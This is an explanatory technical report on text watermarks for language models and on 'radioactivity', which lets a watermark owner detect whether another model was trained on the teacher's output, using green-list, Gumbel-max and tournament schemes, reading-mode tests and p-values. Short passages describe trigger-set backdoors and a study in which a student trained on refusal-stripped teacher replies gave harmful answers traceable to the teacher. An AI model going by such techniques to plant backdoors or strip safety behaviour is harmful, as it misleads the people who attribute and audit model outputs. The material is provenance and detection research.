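# Watermark radioactivity: how a teacher model's text watermark persists in models trained on its output

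## Background: distillation and text watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. Readers cannot see it, but anyone who holds a secret number, the watermark key, can test a passage for it. Researchers designed these watermarks to distinguish machine-written text from human writing, but some machine-written text is also used to train other language models. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that training a model on watermarked text leaves a faint trace of the pattern that the key holder can detect in the new model. They call this radioactivity, a term from earlier work on images altered to leave a trace in any classifier trained on them.

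### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Typical vocabularies contain 50,000 tokens or more, according to *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Given the text so far, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of these powers over the whole vocabulary. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

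Whoever runs the model can make sampling less or more random by dividing the logits by a number called the temperature. If two candidate tokens have logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Near zero, the model almost always picks the token with the highest logit. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens, either by keeping only the k most likely ones (top-k) or by keeping the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p (top-p).

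The draw happens after the neural network has finished its computation. The watermarks described below act only at this stage and leave the network itself unchanged. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the watermark he designed at OpenAI in 2022 as a sort of wrapper over the neural net.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

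The network's weights determine what it computes, and even fairly small models have several billion of them. During training, an optimiser goes through a text position by position and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Developers first do this on an enormous general corpus. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, such as questions with good answers.

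Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory, so many developers use low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead. They freeze the original weights and, for a large weight matrix W, train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has nearly 17 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000, less than 1% as many. But a rank-16 adapter can change W in only 16 independent directions. A variant called Q-LoRA also stores the frozen weights at low precision.

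Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its classic form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which requires access to those probabilities. The form relevant to this report needs only text, so someone with an ordinary customer account can send prompts to the teacher, collect the answers and fine-tune the student on them.

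Distillation is attractive because hiring people to write good instructions and answers by hand is expensive. In their main experiment, Sander and colleagues used Llama-2-chat-7B, a chat model from Meta with seven billion weights, as the teacher. They repeatedly gave it an instruction and three example question-and-answer pairs and had it write the next twenty, until they had 100,000 pairs, or about 14 million tokens. They then fine-tuned an older model, Llama-1-7B, on these pairs. Distillation can also happen by accident, as when a firm pays crowd workers for human-written data and the workers paste in answers from ChatGPT.

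### From the key to a seed

A company could recognise its own model's text without a watermark by logging every output and searching the log, or by training a classifier to tell machine text from human text. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson objected that logging raises privacy problems and that the classifier would probably get worse as models come to write more like people. He proposed a watermark that replaces the sampler's ordinary random numbers with numbers that look random but that the holder of a key can recompute later.

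The usual method starts from the last k tokens of the text, called the watermark window. A program combines these tokens with the key using a hash function, which scrambles its input into a single large number. In Sander and colleagues' implementation, a running value starts at zero. For each token in the window, the program multiplies the value by the key, adds the token's number in the vocabulary and keeps the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴ − 1. The final value seeds a pseudo-random number generator. The same window and key therefore always yield the same random numbers, but changing one token in the window yields unrelated numbers.

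The choice of k is a compromise. Replacing one word spoils the check on that word and on the k tokens after it, so a shorter window withstands editing better. But short windows recur often, and the same preferences recur with them, which an attentive reader might eventually notice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues seeded their basic version with a single preceding token. Sander and colleagues mostly used two, and Aaronson's prototype scored runs of five tokens, a window of four.

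### The green list

Kirchenbauer and colleagues use the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In their simplest version, the lists are the same size and the sampler is not allowed to pick red tokens. This makes detection easy, because a human writer would use red tokens about half the time. However, "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", and the sampler can't pick "Obama" at the windows where it is red.

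Their practical version is softer because red tokens remain possible. The green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, and the sampler adds a fixed amount δ to the logit of every green token before the softmax.

Sander and colleagues used γ = 0.25 and δ = 3. If every token is equally likely before watermarking, the green tokens hold 25% of the probability. Adding 3 to a green token's logit multiplies its weight in the softmax by e³, or about 20.1. The green tokens then have a total weight of about 0.25 × 20.1 = 5.02, against 0.75 for the red tokens, so the expected share of green tokens in the text rises from 25% to 5.02/5.77, or about 87%.

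Real distributions are seldom flat. *Optimizing watermarks for large language models* (2023) gives the general formula. If the green tokens hold a probability Γ before the bias, they gain

Γ(1 − Γ)(e^δ − 1) / (1 − Γ + Γe^δ).

With Γ = 0.25, the gain is 62 percentage points, from 25% to 87%. The gain shrinks towards zero as Γ approaches 0 or 1, which happens when a single token has nearly all the probability. The soft rule's advantage is that it has a strong effect where many words would fit and little effect where only one does.

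A bias of this strength will still occasionally make the sampler pass over the only word that fits. Suppose that word has 99% of the probability and is red, and the remaining 1% is spread over many other tokens, a quarter of them green. The bias raises the green tokens' combined probability from 0.25% to nearly 5% and lowers the fitting word's probability to between 94% and 95%.

### The Gumbel-max rule

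Aaronson's scheme avoids that drawback. The seeded generator gives every token in the vocabulary its own number R between 0 and 1. The sampler then picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives to that token.

In Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the example sentence "The weather today was cold and" could well continue with "overcast" or "grey", but hardly with "nubilous". Suppose the model gives these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, and the generator gives "overcast" an R of 0.5 and "grey" an R of 0.7. Then "overcast" scores 0.5^(1/0.6), or 0.32, and "grey" scores 0.7^(1/0.399), or 0.41, so "grey" is chosen even though it was less likely. "Nubilous" would need an R above 0.999 to score higher, because its R is raised to the power of 1,000.

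The rule picks each token exactly as often as the model intended. To see why, take the logarithm. The largest R^(1/p) belongs to the token with the smallest value of −ln(R)/p. If R is uniformly random, −ln(R) follows the exponential distribution, the one that describes waiting times, and dividing by p turns it into the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. The sampler is in effect running a race between such events, and in a race of this kind each event comes first with a probability proportional to its rate. The rates sum to 1, so the token with probability p wins with probability p. (The name comes from an equivalent formula that adds random noise of a type called Gumbel to ln p and takes the maximum.)

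However, the key and the prompt fully determine the output, so with a fixed key the model gives the same answer to the same question every time. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that switches at random between two keys to restore some variety.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini chatbot and that Anthropic has adapted for Claude, achieves a similar result by a different method. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes a knockout tournament that selects each token. Several scoring functions take the seed as input, and each assigns every token in the vocabulary a pseudorandom 0 or 1 that anyone with the key can recompute.

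With three functions, the sampler draws eight candidates, possibly with repeats, from the model's own distribution and pairs them off. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The sampler then compares the four winners in pairs using the second function, and the last two candidates using the third. The winner becomes the next token. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running every round literally would take over a billion candidates per token, and they also give a vectorised form of the calculation.

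In a single round, a token with probability p and score g wins with probability p(1 + g − G), where G is the total probability of the tokens with a score of 1. If G is one half, a token with score 1 rises to 1.5p and a token with score 0 falls to 0.5p, so the winner has a score of 1 three-quarters of the time. Over all possible keys, g and G have the same average, so the token's average probability of winning is still p. Each further round adds less evidence than the one before, because every round reduces the randomness left in the distribution.

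### What distortion-free means

A watermark is distortion-free if it leaves each next-token probability unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. Formally, for every distribution μ and every token y, the sampler must output y with probability μ(y) over the randomness of the key material (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023, *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*). The Gumbel-max rule and tournament sampling with two candidates per match meet this condition, but the green list does not. In the example of the word with 99% probability, the green list lowers that probability to below 95% under keys that make the word red and raises it by less than one percentage point under keys that make it green, so the average is about 96%.

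Researchers have not always agreed on which watermarks count as distortion-free. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not count Aaronson's scheme, because hashing the preceding tokens biases the text towards certain short sequences. They found prompts that made the bias obvious, such as a request for a list of 20 movies. Dathathri and colleagues later cleared up much of the confusion by defining several grades of the term. In the weakest grade, which this report uses, only the single next token must keep its distribution on average over the keys. In stronger grades, the same must hold for a whole response or for several responses. To meet these, the sampler has to stop watermarking whenever a window of preceding tokens repeats.

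The disagreement was more about a word than about the facts. Aaronson had said on AXRP that his rule systematically favours certain runs of tokens. An average over all keys includes keys that nobody is using. A company that keeps using one key publishes text with fixed biases, which a detector needs in order to find the watermark.

### Scoring a text

The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the prompt. It goes through the text token by token, recomputes the random numbers from each window and scores how well the token fits them. With a green list, this means counting the green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a watermarked passage of 36 tokens, generated with γ = 0.25. It contains 28 green tokens, while a passage written without knowledge of the key should contain about 9.

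To judge such a surplus, they divide it by its standard deviation. With T tokens, of which s are green,

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which here gives a little over 7. From z follows the p-value: the probability of a score at least this high if the text had no link to the key. It is not the probability that a human wrote the text, though people often read it so. A threshold of z = 4 would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts.

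Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the 36-token passage, using a bell-curve approximation that is poor far out in the tail. The green count of an unmarked text follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from a biased coin, and the exact binomial probability of 28 or more green tokens out of 36 is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. This is several hundred times larger but still overwhelming evidence. Sander and colleagues use the exact binomial formula, as does *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026), and it is the safer choice for reporting very small p-values.

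Repeated text can make even an exact formula unreliable. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats "Barack Obama" thirty times contains thirty green tokens that all result from one random choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest counting each combination of window and token only once.

The Gumbel-max detector sums −ln(1 − R) over the tokens of the text, so a token with R close to 1 contributes a lot. In unmarked text, each term averages 1 and the sum over N tokens follows a gamma distribution, which gives the p-value. The basic SynthID-Text score is the average of all the zeros and ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues rescore the text under many new random keys and rank the real key's score among the results, which gives a p-value without a formula for the distribution. With 999 random keys, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000.

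### Why entropy limits the signal

All of these schemes depend on the model having more than one plausible next token. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is, and where it is low, the watermark can have little effect. Aaronson's example is "The ball rolls down the", after which GPT gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%. A list of prime numbers leaves almost no room for a watermark, and most computer code leaves little.

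The Gumbel-max score shows this dependence. If only one token is possible, it is chosen whatever its R, and its term in the sum averages 1, as in unmarked text. The average rises to 1.5 with two equally likely tokens and to 2.9 with ten. According to Aaronson, the number of tokens a detector needs generally grows with one over the square of the average entropy, so text with half the entropy must be four times as long. The required length grows only logarithmically as the tolerated error rate falls.

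For the green list, Kirchenbauer and colleagues proved a lower bound on the expected number of green tokens. The bound is the length of the text times the flat-distribution share (87% in the example above) times a measure they call spike entropy, which approaches 1 for flat distributions over many tokens and falls as the probability gathers on a few. They tested the bound on texts of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The bound was 142 green tokens on average, and they counted 159.5. At the threshold z = 4 they detected 98.4% of the texts, including all of the three-quarters with the highest spike entropy. The texts they missed were typically passages the model had reproduced nearly word for word from its training data.

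Models that follow instructions are harder to watermark than models that only continue a text. Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect their watermark in 35 tokens from LLaMA-7B at a p-value of 0.01, even after random edits to 40% or more of the tokens. They also tested Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its responses had a median length of around 100 tokens, but the watermark was detectable at that p-value in only about a quarter of them. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can lower entropy further.

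The setting that gave 87% green tokens on a flat distribution has a weaker effect on the teacher's text. Sander and colleagues report that it yields a p-value of about 10⁻⁶ on 100 tokens of that text, which requires about 48 green tokens where chance would give 25. The watermark is a strong tendency across many token choices, but many individual tokens go against it.

Every detector described so far takes a text as input and outputs a result about that text. But a text can also be used as training data. As explained above, fine-tuning raises the probability of each next token in the training text, including tokens that were chosen only because of a watermark key. What happens when a model is trained on such texts?

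## What radioactivity is and how a student inherits a watermark

### Marked pictures

Researchers first asked this question about images. In *Radioactive data* (2020), Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues wanted to detect whether a developer had trained a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories, on a particular image collection. An ordinary image watermark does not work for this, because training ignores patterns that don't help distinguish the categories. So the researchers gave each category its own mark.

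A classifier of this kind turns a picture into a list of d numbers, called features, and compares them with one weight vector per category. Sablayrolles and colleagues chose a random direction u in feature space for each category, then adjusted the pixels of that category's pictures until their features shifted slightly along u. The changes were invisible to the eye, and the labels stayed correct. Training builds a category's weight vector from weighted sums of its pictures' features, so the vector also tilts towards u.

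The test measures the cosine similarity between the trained classifier's weight vectors and the secret directions. If the classifier wasn't trained on the marked pictures, the secret directions are random relative to its weights, so each cosine has a mean of zero and a variance of 1/d, where d is the dimension of the vectors. A clearly positive value therefore gives a small p-value. The name comes from the radioactive tracers that hospitals follow through the body in a similar way.

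The trials used ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories. With marks on 1% of the pictures, a ResNet-18 network trained from scratch on random crops of each picture gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴, and its accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. When the training used only centre crops, the p-value was about 0.2. The mark also carried over to networks of a different design from the one that had produced it. With 1% of the pictures marked, the p-value was about 10⁻⁷ for ResNet-50 and about 10⁻² for VGG-16. A tester who could see only the classifier's confidence scores needed marks on roughly 20% of the pictures.

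Sablayrolles and colleagues also distilled a marked network by training a second network to imitate its output probabilities. Testing the second network for the mark gave a p-value just under 10⁻³ when 2% of the original pictures were marked, and about 10⁻³⁴ when 10% were. They did not claim that the mark would survive a determined opponent. A developer who analysed the feature space could probably find the marking direction.

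Those marks existed only to survive training. A text watermark exists to identify text, and Sander and colleagues describe its radioactivity as a byproduct.

### Two definitions

Sander and colleagues define radioactivity separately for texts and for models. Both definitions use a suspect model B, a statistical test T and a null hypothesis H₀, the assumption the test is meant to refute.

- **Text radioactivity:** a dataset D is α-radioactive for T if H₀ holds whenever B did not train on D, and T can reject H₀ with a p-value below α.
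- **Model radioactivity:** a model A is α-radioactive for T if H₀ holds whenever B did not train on outputs of A, and T can reject H₀ with a p-value below α.

Testing for text radioactivity means trying to refute the claim that B never learned from a particular set of texts, while testing for model radioactivity means trying to refute the claim that B never learned from anything A wrote. Refuting the second claim establishes less, because it doesn't show which of A's outputs B learned from. But it is often more useful, because the owner of A may not know which outputs a competitor collected.

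In practice, H₀ is a hypothesis about a score. For a green-list watermark, the hypothesis is that the number of green tokens follows the binomial distribution expected by chance. The definitions require H₀ to hold for every innocent model. If an innocent model could score high, for example by repeating green tokens from its prompt, rejecting H₀ would prove nothing about its training. Much of the work in designing a test goes into ruling out such cases.

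A small α means strong radioactivity, while an α near 0.5 is no evidence of it. The value of α depends on the data, the student and the test, so the same dataset can be strongly radioactive for a tester who has the student's weights but not measurably so for one who sees only a few of the student's answers.

Later writers use the word more loosely. In *TextSeal*, Sander and colleagues call the watermark itself radioactive if a model trained on the marked text inherits a detectable token bias.

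### What the student learns

Suppose the teacher uses the Gumbel-max rule and, after a certain window, assigns two possible next words a probability of 0.5 each. The key and the window give these words the numbers 0.9 and 0.4. The sampler compares 0.9^(1/0.5), which is 0.81, with 0.4^(1/0.5), which is 0.16, and picks the first word because its result is larger. As long as the key stays the same, the sampler will pick the first word every time the same window and probabilities recur, whereas an unwatermarked teacher would use each word about half the time.

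When a student is trained on the text, the average change to a word's logit is proportional to q − p, where q is the word's share of the occurrences in the training text and p is the student's current probability for it. If the student also starts at 0.5, the average change from unwatermarked text is zero, because the effects of the two words cancel. In the watermarked text, q is 1 for the first word, so every occurrence raises its logit until the student nearly always predicts that word too.

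In practice, the teacher's probabilities vary between passages that share a window, because they depend on all the preceding text and the window covers only the last few tokens. The keyed numbers stay at 0.9 and 0.4, so the first word wins wherever its probability is above roughly 10%. At exactly 10%, it scores 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and narrowly loses to the other word's 0.36. The window therefore favours the same word in almost every passage where both words are plausible, though it doesn't fix which word comes next.

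A green list produces a softer version of the same regularity. If one of two equally likely words is green and the other red, a bias of δ = 3 raises the green word's probability from 50% to about 95%. If both have the same colour, the watermark doesn't change their relative odds, so the student learns nothing about the watermark from that choice.

The student learns many separate token preferences, each tied to a window that occurred in its training text, but it never acquires the key. The hash function makes the preferences after one window unrelated to those after any other, so there is no general rule to learn from examples. Sander and colleagues conclude that the trace can show only after windows from the training text, and that on other text the student's choices look random to the detector. A different key would have favoured other tokens after the same windows, so *Watermark Basins*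 (2026), a paper on detecting distilled models from their outputs, describes the trace as key-specific.

Repetition strengthens a preference, but a student can inherit the watermark without it. Even a single memorised sentence contains tokens the teacher generated using the key, and these score above average for that key.

### Why a distortion-free watermark can be learned

The Gumbel-max rule is distortion-free, so it may seem odd that a student can learn anything from it.

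The rule is neutral only on average over all possible keys. In the example, another key might have given the two words 0.2 and 0.7, and the rule would have picked the second word. Over all possible keys, it picks each word half the time, which matches the teacher's original probabilities. But the student trains on text made with one key, under which the rule picks the first word every time. If the teacher drew a fresh key for every token, these preferences would cancel out and the student would not inherit the watermark.

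Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked this out formally in *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*. A key collision occurs when the sampler uses the same secret key with the same window more than once. Suppose two answers to the same prompt could each begin with either of the two words. They begin with the same word half the time under ordinary sampling, but always do with the watermark. Each answer has the right distribution when averaged over keys, but the joint distribution of the pair is wrong.

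They prove that under key collisions, any watermark that carries a signal must change the joint distribution of several answers. A training set is a large collection of answers generated under one key, so it contains the correlations between answers that averaging over keys hides.

Using more keys makes collisions less likely but raises the detector's false-positive rate. If each key has a false-positive rate of p₀, a detector that tries M independent keys and accepts any match has a false-positive rate of 1 − (1 − p₀)^M. With 1,000 keys and a p₀ of 0.001, that rate is 63%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of keys has to stay limited and that collisions are inevitable.

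### Teaching a watermark on purpose

The best direct evidence that a network can absorb such preferences comes from a deliberate attempt to teach them. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could produce watermarked text from its weights alone, with an ordinary sampler and no key. This would be useful for models with public weights, because their users can switch off a special sampler.

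They tried two methods, with Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student. In logit-based distillation, the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities, as in classic distillation, but after the watermark had altered them. This method requires the two models to share a vocabulary, but the training text can be ordinary human writing. In sampling-based distillation, the teacher wrote 640,000 watermarked passages of 256 tokens each, and the student trained on them as plain text. Each method used about 164 million tokens, more than ten times the amount in Sander and colleagues' instruction data.

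Each finished model then generated 5,000 passages of 200 tokens. The table gives the median p-value across these passages, each tested separately. An unwatermarked model would have a median of about 0.5.

| Watermark | Teacher with watermark | Student, logit-based | Student, sampling-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, k = 0, δ = 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list, k = 1, δ = 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
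| Green list, k = 1, δ = 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Green list, k = 2, δ = 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Gumbel-max, k = 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Gumbel-max, k = 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Gumbel-max, k = 4 | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The students learned some watermarks almost perfectly. With k = 0, which uses a single green list for all contexts, the student reproduced the watermark about as strongly as the teacher's own sampler did. The weaker bias and the longer windows gave much weaker results. Students also learned the watermark of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which ties its random numbers to a token's position in a fixed sequence instead of to a window. They learned it best when every text started at the same point in the sequence.

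Even the students with weak entries learned the watermark to some degree. A median of 0.1 means that one short passage from the student is poor evidence, but the passages as a group still differ from unwatermarked text. In the sampling-based case with k = 2 and δ = 2, a passage by the student looked more watermarked than a human one in about 74% of comparisons. Training the logit-based student five times longer lowered its median from 0.1 to 0.012, and Gu and colleagues saw no sign that the improvement was levelling off. They wanted a watermark that shows in every short text, but a test for radioactivity can work with much fainter preferences because it can pool hundreds of thousands of tokens from one suspect model.

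A student can inherit the watermark without sharing the teacher's vocabulary or starting point. Pythia 1.4B, a smaller model that splits text into different tokens from Llama's, still learned the green list with k = 1 and δ = 2, at a median p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁶. A student can also carry two watermarks at once, though more weakly. When half of the training passages carried one key and half another, the p-value for the same green-list method rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.01 for one key and 0.03 for the other. This would be expected if the student learns fixed preferences for each window, since two keys often push it towards different tokens. Some of the loss must also come from each key marking only half as much text.

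The student can also inherit the watermark's side effects. In passages from a Gumbel-max teacher with a window of two tokens, 34% of three-token sequences were duplicates, compared with 3% for the unwatermarked model. The student trained on the teacher's text was just as repetitive.

Gu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the logit-based students on ordinary web text. After up to 2,500 steps, or about 41 million tokens, they could no longer detect the watermarks in the students' output. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a public model to keep its watermark. The result is less conclusive about radioactivity, because they again tested single passages of 200 tokens, and a larger sample might have revealed a remaining trace.

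They also pointed out a risk to the teacher's owner. They trained Alpaca-7B, a model that answers many harmful requests, on watermarked replies from the more cautious Llama-2-chat, after removing the refusals. The student gave harmful answers to 71% of a set of toxic questions. Those answers had a median watermark-detection p-value of 0.002, so a detector could attribute them to Llama-2-chat, which had answered none of the questions harmfully.

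### Membership inference

Membership inference is another way to test whether a model trained on a given text, and it needs no watermark. Models tend to predict texts from their training data better than comparable texts they haven't seen, so a tester can check whether the model's prediction error on a suspected text is unusually low.

Sander and colleagues built such a membership inference test for whole collections of texts. They measured the student's error on texts that the teacher had produced for the suspected customer, corrected it for how compressible each text was, and compared the results with those for new texts from the same teacher. The null hypothesis was that the two sets of errors have the same distribution. When the tester held exactly the texts that the student had trained on, the test rejected this hypothesis with p-values of 10⁻³⁰.

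The membership inference test weakens as the student trains on a smaller share of the suspected texts. It stopped giving p-values below 10⁻⁵ when that share was about 2%, as when a customer collects 250,000 answers and trains on 5,000 of them. When the tester had none of the training texts, the results were random. The watermark test still gave p-values below 10⁻⁵ when the share was only 0.1%, because new text by the same teacher contains many of the same windows. Membership inference of this sort also requires the student's probabilities, and the teacher's owner would have to keep a record of everything the teacher writes.

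### Marks in the weights and backdoors

Other techniques mark a model so that its owner can recognise a stolen copy. A weight watermark is a pattern in the network's parameters that the owner checks by inspecting them. A backdoor, or trigger set, is a set of secret inputs that the owner has trained the model to answer in prescribed and otherwise unlikely ways. Both can expose someone who copied the weights, but they don't normally pass to a student, which can inherit a mark only through the outputs it imitates. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) explains that a student copies none of the teacher's weights and that training on ordinary inputs doesn't teach it the secret answers.

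So where a mark is stored matters less than whether it changes the teacher's ordinary text. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) describes a mark in the weights of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many specialised sub-networks. The mark makes certain tokens more likely in contexts that activate particular sub-networks, so it shows in the text. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama 3 model, which has no such sub-networks, on text from each of two marked teachers. Their detector flagged 79% and 81% of the texts by these students, and just over 1% of the texts by students of unmarked teachers.

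A student can inherit a mark from teacher output that isn't text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the students received only numerical scores from the teacher, and none of the scored answers were the teacher's own. They still acquired a mark that was detectable in both the form of their answers and their approach to solving problems.

Backdoors can also be placed in training data, which makes them more like radioactivity. Sablayrolles and colleagues blended a noise pattern into the pictures of one category without changing the labels. The trained classifier was more confident on pictures with the pattern in about 90% of cases. However, the pattern had to be visible, and any other random noise had the same effect, so the result could not show that the classifier had trained on their pictures.

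## How the watermark is detected in a student

The simplest way to look for an inherited watermark is to collect text from the suspected student and run the teacher's ordinary detector on it. Sander and colleagues used this as their baseline and found it far too weak. Their own test uses the same key and scores, but they selected the tokens more carefully and scored far more of them.

### Why the ordinary detector fails

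A student inherits token preferences only for windows that occurred in its training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 2.5 billion possible two-token windows, and 14 million tokens of training text can contain at most 14 million of them, or about 0.6%. Common word pairs recur in almost any text, so much more than 0.6% of the windows in the student's output will have occurred in its training text. After a window that did not occur there, the student's tokens are green no more often than chance. If only a tenth of the training data came from the teacher, the preference may be weak even after a window that did occur.

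The ordinary detector averages over all the text it scores, without any selection. On the teacher's own text, about 100 tokens were enough for a p-value of 10⁻⁶. Sander and colleagues also scored 1.5 million tokens of answers from a student whose training data was 10% watermarked. The typical p-value was about 2 × 10⁻⁵, weaker evidence from 15,000 times as much text.

A small bias is detectable if the sample is large enough. Suppose γ is 0.25, so that a quarter of all tokens are green by chance, and 25.5% of the student's tokens are green. Sander and colleagues scored 225,000 tokens for open models. In a sample of that size, 56,250 green tokens would be expected by chance and the student would have 57,375, an excess of 1,125. The standard deviation is √(225,000 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 205, so the excess is about 5.5 standard deviations and the p-value is about 2 in 100 million.

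In one 600-token essay, the same bias produces 153 green tokens instead of 150, and the standard deviation is 10.6. The excess is about 0.3 standard deviations, and an unrelated model would produce one at least that large about 40% of the time. The excess measured in standard deviations, z, grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so this student would need 120,000 tokens to reach the threshold of z = 4.

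Scoring only the tokens most likely to carry the watermark also strengthens the test. Suppose the 25.5% is an average: a quarter of the tokens follow familiar windows and are green 27% of the time, and the rest are green 25% of the time. If the tester scores only the first group, the excess is still 1,125 tokens, but the standard deviation falls by half. The excess is then 11 standard deviations, and the p-value drops below 10⁻²⁶.

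### Four settings

The tester's options depend partly on their access to the student. With open-model access, the tester can feed the student any text and read its next-token predictions. This is possible, for example, when the developer has published the weights. With closed-model access, the tester can only send prompts and read the answers, as with most chatbots.

Detection also depends on what the teacher's owner knows about the training data. In supervised detection, the owner has kept everything the teacher wrote for the suspected customer. In unsupervised detection, the owner has no such record, perhaps because the customer used other people's accounts. Sander and colleagues consider this the most realistic case. The owner then has the teacher write new watermarked text of the kind the student probably trained on, and relies on that text sharing many windows with the real training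 data.

| | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| **Open model** | Feed the stored teacher texts through the student and score its predictions | Feed new watermarked teacher texts through the student and score its predictions |
| **Closed model** | Prompt the student with the stored questions and score its answers after windows found in the stored texts | Prompt the student with new questions and score its answers after windows found in new teacher texts |

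Many real cases lie between the two columns, because a customer may train on only some of the answers in the owner's records.

### Reading mode

For open models, Sander and colleagues devised a procedure they call reading mode. The student writes nothing. The tester does the following:

1. Feed a watermarked text by the teacher into the student.
2. At each position, note which token the student considers most likely to come next.
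3. Take the last k tokens of the teacher's text before that position as the window, and use the key to work out whether the student's predicted token is green.
4. Continue with the teacher's actual next token, whatever the student predicted.

Suppose the teacher's text begins "The weather is lovely" and k is 2. After "The weather is", the student might predict "nice". The tester checks whether "nice" is on the green list for "weather is", then moves on to the position after "lovely". The tester doesn't count "lovely" itself, because the teacher's tokens are green far more often than chance and counting them would only confirm that the teacher has a watermark.

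After a window that has not yet occurred in the text, an innocent student's prediction is green with probability γ, even if the text it reads is full of green tokens. This is because each of those tokens is green only relative to its own window, and the lists for different windows are unrelated.

Reading mode gives the student the same contexts in which the teacher made its watermarked choices, so few of the scored positions are wasted. It also avoids the randomness of sampling. In an unsupervised comparison where 10% of the training data was watermarked, 250,000 tokens gave a typical p-value of 10⁻¹² in reading mode and 10⁻³ from the student's own answers. Reading mode also needs little compute; running a million tokens through the student took about two hours on one GPU.

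### Prompting and filtering

A tester without access to the student's predictions has to use text the student writes, and can't control which windows appear in it. Sander and colleagues therefore prompted the student with instructions like those in its training data, to steer it towards similar text. They also built a filter, a list of windows that occur in the teacher's watermarked output, and scored a token only if its window was on the list.

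In the supervised setting, the list contains every window in the stored texts. In the unsupervised setting, it contains the windows from 100,000 new watermarked instructions that the teacher generated. The student generated about 1.5 million tokens in response to roughly 10,000 prompts, and about 600,000 of those tokens remained after filtering and de-duplication.

To measure the effect of the filter alone, they applied it to the 1.5 million tokens of answers mentioned above. The typical p-value fell modestly, from 20 in a million to 6 in a million with the unsupervised filter and 3 in a million with the supervised one. The worst of the ten runs improved more, from 0.013 to 0.004 with the unsupervised filter and 0.0002 with the supervised one. The filter also mattered more when they asked the student the questions it had trained on. With only 1% of the training data watermarked and 75,000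 tokens scored, it lowered the p-value from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹².

*Watermark Basins* (2026) still uses this test as the baseline for closed models. The suspect model answers 1,900 mathematics problems, and the tester takes the first 512 tokens of each answer, about a million in total. A token counts only if its window also occurs in 5,000 fresh solutions by the teacher. The paper calls this reliance on recurring windows fragile because longer windows recur less often. It proposes instead a test that ranks the real key against decoy keys.

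If the tester doesn't know what kind of text the student trained on, Sander and colleagues suggest running the test separately on several kinds, such as different languages, and combining the p-values by Fisher's method. The tester adds up −2 ln p over m independent tests and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. For example, three weak p-values of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.03 combine to about 0.004, which is evidence of model radioactivity.

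### When the green count is binomial

All these p-values depend on the null hypothesis that the green count of a student not trained on watermarked text follows the binomial distribution. Sander and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives the conditions under which this holds.

Let x₁, …, x_N be the scored combinations, each made up of a window of k tokens and the token the student produced after it. Let cᵢ be the earlier text in the student's input that precedes the window of xᵢ. The proposition states that the green count of any student that did not train on the teacher's watermarked text follows the binomial distribution B(N, γ), with N trials and success probability γ, if

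1. no two of the combinations x₁, …, x_N are the same, and
2. no combination xᵢ already occurs in its own context cᵢ.

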